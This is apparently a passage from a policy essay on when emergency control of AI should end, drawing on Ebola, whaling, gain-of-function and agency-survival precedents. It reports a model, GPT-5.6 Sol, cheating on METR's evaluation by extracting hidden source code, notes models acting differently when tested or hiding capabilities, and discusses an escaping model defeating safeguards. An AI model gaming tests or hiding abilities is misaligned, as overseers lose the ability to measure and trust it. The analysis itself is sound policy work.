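The waiting period covers people who are incubating the disease, but the virus can also survive in people who have recovered. A warning had come in March 2015, when a woman in Monrovia fell ill with Ebola. Her only known link to the disease was sex with a survivor (Christie, Davies-Wayne and colleagues, 2015, *Possible Sexual Transmission of Ebola Virus*). Traces of the virus occasionally last in semen for many months or even years, according to the review *Ebola Virus Persistence Beyond Acute Infection*. The formula would also have missed this route of transmission, because its serial intervals come from ordinary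 infections.

WHO declared the outbreak over and kept watching, rather than waiting years to rule out infection from survivors. Waiting would have prolonged the emergency for the sake of a few small clusters. The first flare-up had six confirmed cases and the second had three, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*. When WHO declared Liberia's second flare-up over in January 2016, it said that it expected more flare-ups (*Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero*, WHO, 2016).

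Liberia caught all three flare-ups during a 90-day period of extra surveillance, in which health workers tested the dead for Ebola whatever the apparent cause of death. Reinstating Ebola measures in 2016 cost one county of about 105,000 people only an extra $1,755, according to Weah and colleagues. Declaring the outbreak over worked because officials knew roughly how the disease spread and could reverse their decision when they turned out to be partly wrong.

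### Three thousand quiet years

If people knew nothing about how Ebola spreads, they could conclude very little from the 42 quiet days. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each period, the chance of *n* quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* that would still produce such a quiet record 5 per cent of the time, which is close to 3 ÷ n when *n* is fairly large. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Forty-two quiet days would therefore show only that the daily chance of a new case was below about 7 per cent. The rest of the confidence in WHO's rule comes from knowledge of the disease.

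By the same calculation, ten years without an AI catastrophe would show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 26 per cent. Showing from a quiet record alone that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years. That is too long to wait under any emergency law, so a government that required such evidence before giving up its powers would in effect make them permanent.

Software engineers faced this problem with critical aircraft systems, which were required to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) showed that if engineers start with no strong opinion about a program and it runs for some period without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of lasting as long again. To justify a claim of extreme reliability after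 a short test, the engineers would need to have been nearly certain of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that none of the other evidence they considered, including good working practices, backup programs and mathematical proof, could make up the difference.

An AI developer can gather experience faster than an aircraft maker can. It could run a million copies of a model at once and accumulate a billion hours of use in six weeks. But the copies would all have the same flaws, and the results would apply only to conditions like those tested. Nobody can safely test a model in the conditions that matter most, where it has real power and people have stopped checking its work.

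Breaking the catastrophe into steps may be more practical. Suppose an escaping model would have to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a thousand attempts. Engineers would need only about 30 clean trials of each safeguard to show that its failure rate was below one in ten. Near misses, in which one or two safeguards fail, would also give early warning. But a single cause could defeat all three safeguards, and a capable model trying to escape might be one. The chance of all three failing together could then be close to one in ten.

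### Why the record resets with each AI model

Ebola changes slowly enough that what doctors learn in one outbreak helps in the next. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model can do things the last one could not. If a government project kept developing AI for ten years without an incident, its record might cover twenty different models, with about six months' experience of each.

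Halting development would keep the danger steadier, but a period without incidents would then be evidence only about the models that existed when the halt began, not the ones developers would build next.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, which the Ebola virus cannot do.

A recent evaluation shows that measurement can go badly wrong even without deliberate concealment. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed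 the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given here |

The middle estimate comes from R&D World. The top of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

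Part of the trouble is that Sol had reached the test's ceiling. A test whose longest tasks take a person about a day cannot distinguish well between a model that can manage a week's work and one that can manage a year's. Testers can write longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive, and better models may soon master those too.

If a law had allowed emergency controls to end only when the best model's time horizon was below 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under the other two. Whether the emergency could end would have depended on a scoring convention that the legislature had probably never discussed. The choice of convention changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, whereas in South Korea, changing the accepted chance of another MERS case by a factor of twenty moved the date by three days.

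Researchers might eventually solve this by learning to read a model's aims from its internal workings. They would then have something like the doctors' knowledge of incubation periods, and a short record might be enough. Until they can do this, an adjudicator will have to decide without proof.

### Weighing another year of control

A decision to end control does not require certainty that AI is safe. It requires a comparison between another year of control and the alternative. A reasonable rule is to end control when the harm it still prevents is worth less than its cost plus the risk that it becomes permanent:

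r × D < c + p × K

Here *r* is the amount by which control lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe, *D* is the loss from a catastrophe, *c* is the yearly cost of control, *p* is the yearly chance that control becomes permanent, and *K* is the loss if it does.

In an invented example, a year of control does one unit of harm, mostly through delayed medicines and other lost benefits. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and permanent control 400, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that control becomes permanent. The expected harm from another year of control is then 1 + 0.01 × 400, or 5 units. If control lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it prevents 20 units of expected harm and should continue. If it lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, it prevents 2 units and should end. The break-even reduction is 0.5 points.

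The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Loss from catastrophe | Yearly chance of permanence | Loss from permanence | End control if it lowers the yearly risk by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 400 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 | 5% | 400 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 400 | 0.0005 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 point |

Someone who thinks that human extinction is infinitely bad will never end control under this rule. However small *r* becomes, multiplying it by an infinite loss still gives an infinite loss, which no ordinary harm from control can outweigh. The fourth row comes close to this, because control would have to continue even if it prevented only one catastrophe in 200,000 years.

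The last row shows how to avoid this problem. Permanent control by a tyrannical government might also ruin the whole future, and someone who considers it as bad as extinction has to give it the same value. As both losses grow, the yearly harm from control becomes negligible by comparison, and control should end when it is more likely to become permanent in the coming year than to prevent a catastrophe. If permanent control is half as bad as extinction, control should end when *r* falls below half of *p*. The comparison has to use the relative size of the two losses, because treating both as infinite would give no answer.

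If another year would let researchers make future AI safer, the rule should also count that benefit as harm prevented, on the left-hand side. In the first example, research that cut the eventual chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth 10 units, enough to justify another year even if control prevented nothing in the meantime. A government with a productive safety programme therefore has a good reason to wait, and a much stronger one than a government that has learned nothing in five years.

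Control can also fail the test while AI is still dangerous, for instance because a country outside the agreement is building the same systems. Ending control could then be sensible, but the adjudicator should not announce that the danger has passed.

Nobody can measure *r* or *p* precisely. Officials might put *r* at 2 points and companies at 0.1, and it would take about 600 quiet years to show that the risk was below the break-even point of 0.5. A legislature therefore can't write the formula into law and expect a judge to apply it. The formula is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two experts might agree about the danger of AI and differ only about how likely the government is to keep its powers, and more safety tests would not resolve that disagreement. When the estimates remain far apart, the outcome depends on who has to prove what.

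### What an adjudicator could declare met

Legislators can write criteria for ending an emergency that concern the danger itself, defences against it or procedure. An adjudicator could honestly declare only some of these criteria met.

Criteria about the danger itself are the most relevant and usually the hardest to satisfy. One successful demonstration would disprove the claim that "no model can help a novice make a biological weapon", but proving it is almost impossible, for the same reason that Iraq could not prove it had no weapons left. A criterion such as "the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000" is harder still to test, because even a disastrous year would not show what the risk had been beforehand.

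Narrow emergencies are an exception, because evidence can show that the specific risk has passed. If a government took control because a particular flaw was letting thieves copy model weights, engineers could fix the flaw and show that the attack no longer worked. An Ebola outbreak similarly has a known cause and a recognisable end. The fix would not show that AI in general had become safe, but a well-written law would not require that to end the emergency.

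Criteria about defences are easier to check, because people can see whether someone has done the work. A law might require that outside attackers fail to steal any major developer's weights during a six-month trial, or that power companies repair serious software flaws within a week of learning about them. Finke suggests that the parties to a treaty could list unsolved research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI.

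These defences may not be enough. A power company that repairs flaws within a week is safe only if attackers need longer than that to exploit them, and a new model might do it in an hour. Somebody still has to judge how much defence the danger requires, but legislators can make that judgement beforehand and in public. Defences such as faster repairs also remain useful when developers release new models.

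An adjudicator can nearly always tell whether a procedural criterion has been met. One example is whether Sanders's proposed department has its staff and rules. Another, which Finke mentions, is whether every member state has submitted a report, in a set format, on how it would handle advanced AI. These requirements make governments prepare, but a state could submit an excellent report while its laboratories were about to cause a disaster.

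WHO's Ebola rule combines evidence about the danger (42 days without a case) with a defence (working surveillance), and officials keep watching after the outbreak is declared over. Evidence about the danger from AI would be much weaker, so an AI law could make defences and a completed review the conditions for ending emergency control, and use tests of the danger only as grounds for keeping it. One clear demonstration that a model can do something catastrophic would keep control in force. Passing the tests would not end control by itself, because no number of clean tests can show that the ability is absent. The law would have to name in advance the results that keep control in force, or the controlling body could keep adding new ones.

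## Who should have to prove what

An adjudicator who cannot tell whether the danger has passed still has to rule, and the burden of proof then decides the case.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence before the adjudicator, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the adjudicator or lose. The two can fall on different parties. In many American employment discrimination cases, a worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, but the worker still has to persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination. An AI law could likewise require the government to produce its test results but leave the burden of persuasion on the companies.

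Standards of proof also differ. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, which has no official number but might mean a probability of about 75 per cent.

Suppose a government has halted frontier training for three years and companies want the halt to end. After hearing everyone, the adjudicator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the danger has passed.

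| Who has to persuade the adjudicator | Standard | Adjudicator's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, that the danger has passed | Over 50% | 60% | Control ends |
| Government, that the danger persists | Over 50% | 40% | Control ends |
| Companies, that the danger has passed | At least 75% | 60% | Control continues |
| Government, that the danger persists | At least 75% | 40% | Control ends |

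Under the lower standard, the companies win whoever has the burden of proof, which would matter only if the evidence were missing or evenly balanced. Under the higher standard, whoever has the burden loses whenever the chance that the danger has passed is between 25 and 75 per cent. Many honest estimates about AI will fall in that range, so legislators who choose a strict standard will often decide the outcome when they choose who has to meet it.

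The right standard of proof depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If ending control while the danger persists is nine times as bad as continuing it after the danger has passed, control should end only when the adjudicator is at least 90 per cent sure that the danger has passed (9 ÷ (9 + 1)). Legislators could get the same result by letting control continue only if the government shows more than a 10 per cent chance that the danger persists. But if nobody produces any evidence, control continues under the first rule and ends under the second.

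### Making developers prove that it is safe to resume

People who put the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume development or release a model usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This lets a government act before it has proof, but doesn't specify who must prove what afterwards. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further by putting the burden on whoever proposes the activity. Drug regulators also do this when they require a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

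The main argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that nobody can undo the worst outcomes. Developers would also collect much of the profit from resuming while everyone else shared the risk. A company that must prove its model safe also has a reason to pay for better safety tests, but if the government must prove the model dangerous, the company may prefer not to investigate the risks closely.

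The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug company can try its product on a few thousand patients and stop if they fall ill, whereas an AI company cannot test on a small scale whether its model would take over the world. The AI company might therefore fail to meet the burden of proof even if its model were safe.

### Making the controlling body prove that control is still needed

The opposing case begins with the principle that people in a free country do not normally have to justify being left alone, and that a government has to give reasons for restricting them. This argument is strongest when controls apply to individual researchers, their publications and their computers. It is weaker when they apply to a large company's training run, which could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

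Another argument is that whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it. Under a government monopoly, that is usually the controlling body. But if the government has only halted private work, the companies still have their models and the engineers who understand them. The burden of production should therefore fall on whichever side holds the evidence, and sometimes on both.

The third argument is that if companies had to prove AI safe only by pointing to an absence of incidents, they would always fail, and the controls would become permanent without any legislature having voted for that.

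### Precaution against both choices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. If the principle forbids any choice that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

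Ending emergency control might allow a catastrophe, and continuing it might entrench an authoritarian government or delay cures. Requiring proof that either choice is safe would therefore rule out both.

Supporters of precaution can reply that the two risks are unequal, because ending an emergency too early may be irreversible. This is a good reply only if continuing it too long is reversible. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, which has governments take extra care against the worst outcomes but also weigh the costs and dangers of the precautions. Under that principle, precaution can justify a stricter standard of proof in some cases, but it doesn't settle who should have to meet it.

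### The whaling ban that outlasted its review

Much can depend on the default rule, as it did at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. On 23 July 1982 it voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986, over the strong objections of eight whaling nations, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Earlier catch limits had worked badly, and scientists were unsure how many whales were left.

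The new paragraph, printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set catch limits of zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter". It also committed members to a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which they would "consider" other limits, but it did not require them to raise the limits above zero.

Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. If 28 members vote, 21 have to agree and eight can block the change. The ban therefore continued unless its opponents could win that majority, and missing the 1990 date would not have ended it.

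According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits. The procedure uses surveys of whale numbers and records of past catches, and gives lower limits when the surveys are uncertain or out of date. It therefore had its own burden of proof, since whalers who wanted to catch more would have to supply better evidence.

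In 1992 IWC members accepted the calculations behind the method but wanted further steps before using it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries at the meeting voted for this compromise and 11 abstained. Only Norway voted against it, because it wanted the ban to end immediately. Iceland left the IWC the same week. The following year Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest because members had still not adopted the method.

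Members of the International Whaling Commission accepted a method for setting catch limits in 1994. *Whales for missiles*, in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, warned that the ban might be less than a year from ending. But the members had agreed that they also needed inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to the limits. A year later the British government told Parliament that there had been little progress on this wider scheme (Hansard, 1995), and the zero catch limits "remained unchanged" in the commission's annual report (International Whaling Commission, 1998). Talks on the scheme reached an impasse in 2006. In 2018 members rejected a Japanese proposal to resume some commercial whaling, and Japan left the next year.

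There were good reasons to keep the ban. The procedure could show how many whales people might safely kill, but not that they would stop at that number. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), members recalled that deficiencies in the old system had led them to impose the ban. At about that time, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them. Whales also breed slowly, so they could take decades to recover from another period of overhunting, and few people outside the whaling communities lost much by waiting.

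But some members opposed commercial whaling on principle and would have voted against it whatever the inspectors could do. The inspection scheme was a reasonable requirement, but it also let governments that would never accept whaling appear to be waiting for evidence. As with American policy on Iraq's sanctions, meeting the written condition might not have been enough.

A different default could have reversed the result. Suppose the zero limits had expired in 1990 unless three-quarters of the voters renewed them. If all 37 members present in 1982 had voted on renewal, ten could have ended the ban, only two more than the number of whaling nations that had objected to it. But the members might then have returned to the old, failed way of setting limits. An AI law that makes controls lapse by default needs to specify adequate rules to replace them.

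### A pause that ended when a review procedure existed

The US government chose an easier condition for pausing some research on dangerous viruses. On 17 October 2014, it stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Accidents at federal laboratories had led officials to reconsider the risks, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

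The U.S. Government said the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* reported that the White House expected this to happen in 2015. The health department did not publish a framework for reviewing these experiments until 19 December 2017. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, as it announced in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

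The government had a panel from several disciplines review individual gain-of-function experiments before funding them, instead of requiring anyone to show that such research was safe in general. At one point the panel had reviewed only two proposals, according to the NIH.

Like the whaling ban, this pause would have continued if nobody had acted, and it lasted two years longer than expected. But one government could end it by finishing a document. The default rule hurt the whalers most because lifting their ban required the votes of three-quarters of a divided commission.

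A government that can easily end a pause can also start another. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, one day before a stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect. He gave officials 120 days to replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

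The U.S. government issued the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, but the suspension continued. The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) had called for a suspension "at least until" the policy was complete, so completing it did not have to end the suspension. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the suspension in place until agencies have published guidance and set up the new review system. One passage gives agencies 180 days to publish the guidance and another gives 120, and there is no consequence for missing either deadline. The shorter period ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School still listed the affected research as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance.

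Even after the suspension ends, the policy permanently bars federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous, and it sets no condition for lifting the bar. A single independent review body examines experiments that might meet the definition and recommends whether to fund them. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work raises the concern, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they deliberately make a false declaration. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers report no concern.

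The policy's standard of proof could be useful for AI. Under it, a project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count, so researchers don't have to prove that a disaster is impossible.

Microbiologists have made an objection much like Sunstein's. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning research that could help detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

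### A burden that grows heavier with time

One compromise is to require only modest evidence from the controlling body when it imposes control, then stronger evidence at each renewal. For example, it might have to show a 10 per cent chance of serious danger at the start, 25 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three. If the adjudicator put the chance at 40 per cent throughout, control would survive the first renewal and end at the second.

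American immigration law has a similar rule. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), a case about people whom the government had ordered to leave but no country would take, the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that detaining them for six months was reasonable. After that, if a detainee gives good reason to think that removal is unlikely in the reasonably foreseeable future, the government must rebut this with evidence or release the person. The Court added that the longer the detention lasts, the shorter that "foreseeable future" has to be.

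A burden of proof that rises over time suits the way emergencies usually develop. On the first day, officials need to act quickly and nobody has good evidence. After three years, officials have had time and money to gather evidence, and if they still have only suspicions, that counts against them. The controlling body may also have become harder to remove, which makes each further renewal more dangerous.

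### When the danger grows too

The compromise works less well if AI becomes more dangerous in the meantime. During a halt, researchers may still find better algorithms and chipmakers may still produce better chips, so the first model developers train after the halt could be far more powerful than the last one they trained before it. Under the schedule, the government would then have to provide more proof just as ending the emergency too early became more dangerous.

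The burden of persuasion on those who want to continue emergency control should grow over time only if the harm from wrongly continuing it grows faster than the harm from wrongly ending it. Suppose that at the start, wrongly ending control would do 90 units of harm and wrongly continuing it would do 10. Control should then continue as long as the chance of danger is above 10 per cent (10 ÷ (90 + 10)). If after five years the government is so entrenched that wrongly continuing control would do 90 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and a heavier burden makes sense. But if the harm from wrongly ending control has also grown ninefold, to 810 units, the threshold is still 10 per cent and the burden should stay the same.

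A growing danger will often produce incidents and alarming test results, so supporters of the schedule can answer that it should be easier to prove. But a halt stops some of the experiments that would reveal the danger, and a capable model may hide what it can do.

It would be safer to increase the burden of production instead. The government might get its first renewal with a summary of its evidence, but by the third it would have to give outside experts its raw test results and show what its safety research had achieved. An honest government could meet this burden however the danger developed, because officials control the work it requires. The drawback is that a diligent government could renew its powers indefinitely.

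The burden of persuasion for keeping the controlling body's exclusive right to develop frontier models, the most dangerous power to leave in place, could still rise over time. But anyone who wanted to publish a model's weights would have to prove that doing so was safe, no matter how many years had passed.

Some drafters might prefer to restart the schedule when a new danger appears. This would be fair if the danger really were new, since officials would have had little time to study it. But if the controlling body could restart the schedule itself, it could return to the lightest burden of proof whenever a renewal looked difficult.

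## Whether bodies set up to fight a threat keep finding new ones

A controlling body that wanted to restart its schedule would need a new danger to justify it. It would have reasons to look for one, since its budget, status and powers all depend on a threat. A body can prolong an emergency by continuing to cite the original danger, as WHO has done with polio for twelve years. It could also admit that the original danger has passed and announce another, which would let it meet every termination criterion without ever giving up control.

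Officials might keep finding new threats for selfish reasons, to protect their jobs and budgets. They might also do it because they are committed to a good team they have built and want it to stay useful. Or they might do it without noticing, because their idea of what counts as dangerous has widened. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, guaranteeing officials other jobs would reduce the selfish motive but would not correct an honest mistake about what is dangerous.

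### Officials who gain from a bigger budget

The standard version of the selfish explanation comes from the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation and power tend to grow with it. Since only the bureau knows what its work costs, it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the legislature that funds it, and the legislature will accept as long as the whole programme seems worth its price.

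Suppose a legislature values the first team of AI inspectors at $10 million a year and each further team at $1 million less than the one before. Each team costs $4 million a year. The legislature should stop at seven teams, because the eighth would be worth only $3 million. But 13 teams are together worth $52 million and cost $52 million, so the legislature would accept 13 if the only alternative were having none. A new danger makes every team seem more valuable, and the legislature has to rely on the inspectors' bureau to describe the danger.

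The evidence that agencies seek out new threats is weaker than the argument that they would. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that officials in fast-growing American agencies earned little more than those in other agencies. Some agencies also decline to take on new threats. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson concluded in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than size. The head of a national AI project might not care much about a bigger budget either, but would find it much harder to give up a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the country.

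### Staff who want to stay useful

The classic example of a committed organisation is the American charity now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine and the huge trial that showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked. The charity then had local chapters all over the country and a famous fundraising campaign, but polio was about to disappear. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It later concentrated on birth defects, and in 2003 it began a campaign against premature birth.

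The sociologist David Sills studied the charity's volunteers before the change, in *The Volunteers* (1957). They valued what they had built together, and he expected the organisation to find a new goal.

Birth defects were a real problem, and the charity's work on them did a lot of good. But the charity already existed and went looking for a purpose, which is a poor way to choose one. Donors who disagreed could stop giving, an option that people living under emergency control of AI would not have.

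NATO also outlived its original purpose. Western governments formed the alliance in 1949 against the Soviet Union. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, NATO's members adopted a strategy that emphasised instability, ethnic rivalries and the spread of advanced weapons. The alliance later fought in Bosnia and Kosovo and commanded an international force in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, defending Europe against Moscow became NATO's main task again.

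Supporters can say that keeping NATO was sensible insurance. Some critics think its eastward expansion helped provoke Russia and so revive the threat that justified the alliance. Member governments, not NATO's staff, kept it going, and they cut their forces sharply in the 1990s. A government could do something similar with AI by ending its monopoly but keeping a small group of experts in case the danger returned.

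### When the idea of a threat widens

People can also widen their idea of a threat without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each. The students had to say whether each dot was blue.

For one group of students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, the share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 per cent by dot 351 and stayed there. The first group judged the same colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began to call some colours blue that they had earlier called not blue.

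The researchers ran seven studies in all.

| What the students judged | Students | What the researchers changed | Idea of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | Widened |
| Blue dots | 39 | They also told students that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| Blue dots | 91 | They also asked some students to stay consistent, and offered some of those money | Widened |
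| Blue dots | 37 | For some students, the share fell from 50 to 6 per cent at once | Widened |
| Blue dots | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals became rarer | Widened |

The money was a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students. On the researchers' statistical measure, the effect was about 30 per cent smaller among students who could win the bonus than among those who got no special instructions. It was larger among students who were only asked to be consistent. Telling officials to keep their standards steady is therefore unlikely to be enough.

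The study of research proposals is the closest to what an AI regulator does. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the doubtful ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant and tell them it relieves itching. Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning people in institutions may fail to recognise their own success because they too judge more strictly as problems become rarer.

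### Replications, and the opposite mistake

Other researchers have found the effect, though not every time. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated it with colours. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found a small effect when 138 students judged which behaviours were part of a mental illness. However, their study had only about a 65 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

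In 2024 Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats psychology experiments, tried to replicate a related study of how women judge body size. It found no significant effect among 201 participants, probably because the design it copied showed them too few bodies of ambiguous size. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change* seeks volunteers to repeat the work. In a March 2026 comment there, Lukas Roeseler said he had reproduced the first dot study but his student had failed to replicate it with new participants online.

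*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) adds a more important qualification. When blue dots became rare and nobody told participants whether their answers were right, they called more dots blue, as before. When they were told after each dot, they called fewer dots blue and missed even some obvious ones. This is probably because most mistakes are false alarms when targets are rare, and people who can see their mistakes try to avoid them.

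People whose jobs involve looking for rare threats often make the opposite mistake and miss them. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals miss fake identity documents when the fakes are rare. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, people without feedback showed only a weak, statistically non-significant widening.

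Officials in charge of an AI emergency would get lopsided feedback. Everyone would hear about a disaster the officials failed to prevent, but nothing would show that they had been wrong to block a harmless model. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Kunar and colleagues, describes a similar test with people looking for cancer in breast scans. Feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed made them too quick to see cancer.

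All these experiments were short and tested individuals, not organisations with written rules. They also predict that people will widen their idea of danger only when danger is becoming rarer. If AI incidents became more common, the dot study in which the share increased suggests that officials would start to overlook things that would once have alarmed them.

### How often agencies close

If threat-fighting bodies always found new threats, few of them would ever close. Studies of US government agencies differ on how often they close. Herbert Kaufman, whose work did much to spread the belief that agencies are immortal, found in 1976 that 148 of the 175 organisations in the federal government in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. In 2002 the political scientist David Lewis found that 251 of 426 agencies established since 1946, or 59 per cent, had gone by 1997, according to Wilson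 Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Much of the difference comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman began with those that existed in a single year, and such a list contains few short-lived ones. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, of which five last two years and five last 50. On any day it will have about 10 short-lived agencies and 250 long-lived ones. Someone who lists them that day will conclude that 96 per cent of agencies last for decades, although half of new agencies close within two years. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he counted the ones that closed quickly.

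Kaufman and Lewis also defined an organisation's death differently. Kaufman treated an organisation as alive if it kept a continuous identity, even when its tasks changed, so a body that swapped one threat for another would count as a survivor. Many of the agencies Lewis counted as dead had passed their work to other bodies. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, became part of the Economic Policy Board a year later. An AI emergency body could close in Lewis's sense while another department went on using its powers.

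Lewis's results also suggest that agencies often close for political reasons. An agency was less likely to survive under a president from the opposite party to the president in office when it was created. Small agencies and those created by executive order also closed more often. This is some comfort to people who fear permanent control, but it means an AI agency might close because of an election while AI was still dangerous.

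### Two bodies that finished

WHO's smallpox eradication programme is the best example of a body that closed when its work was done. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, a commission of experts certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly announced it in May 1980. The virus had no animal host and caused an obvious rash, so search teams could establish that it had gone. Governments also wanted to finish, because they could then stop paying for a vaccine that occasionally killed people. Many staff had temporary posts or were on loan from other organisations, and could move to other health work. However, two laboratories still keep the virus, and WHO oversees research on it.

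From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, partly to protect the industry from ruinous competition. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged less, so people could see what would happen without it. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn, who wanted to dismantle the board's controls, as its chairman. The next year Congress set separate dates for ending the route controls, the fare controls and the board itself. The board closed on schedule at the end of 1984, and other departments took over its remaining duties.

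Dangerous AI has no sign as easy to see as a rash, and a worldwide halt would leave no place without one for comparison. Legislators could still give the body's staff temporary posts with jobs to return to, set a separate end date for each power, and choose a head who wants to finish the job.

### The charge against AI companies and safety bodies

Critics already accuse people who warn about AI of profiting from fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to get rules that would hurt start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for a largely automated spying campaign. The AI researcher Yann LeCun responded by accusing the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

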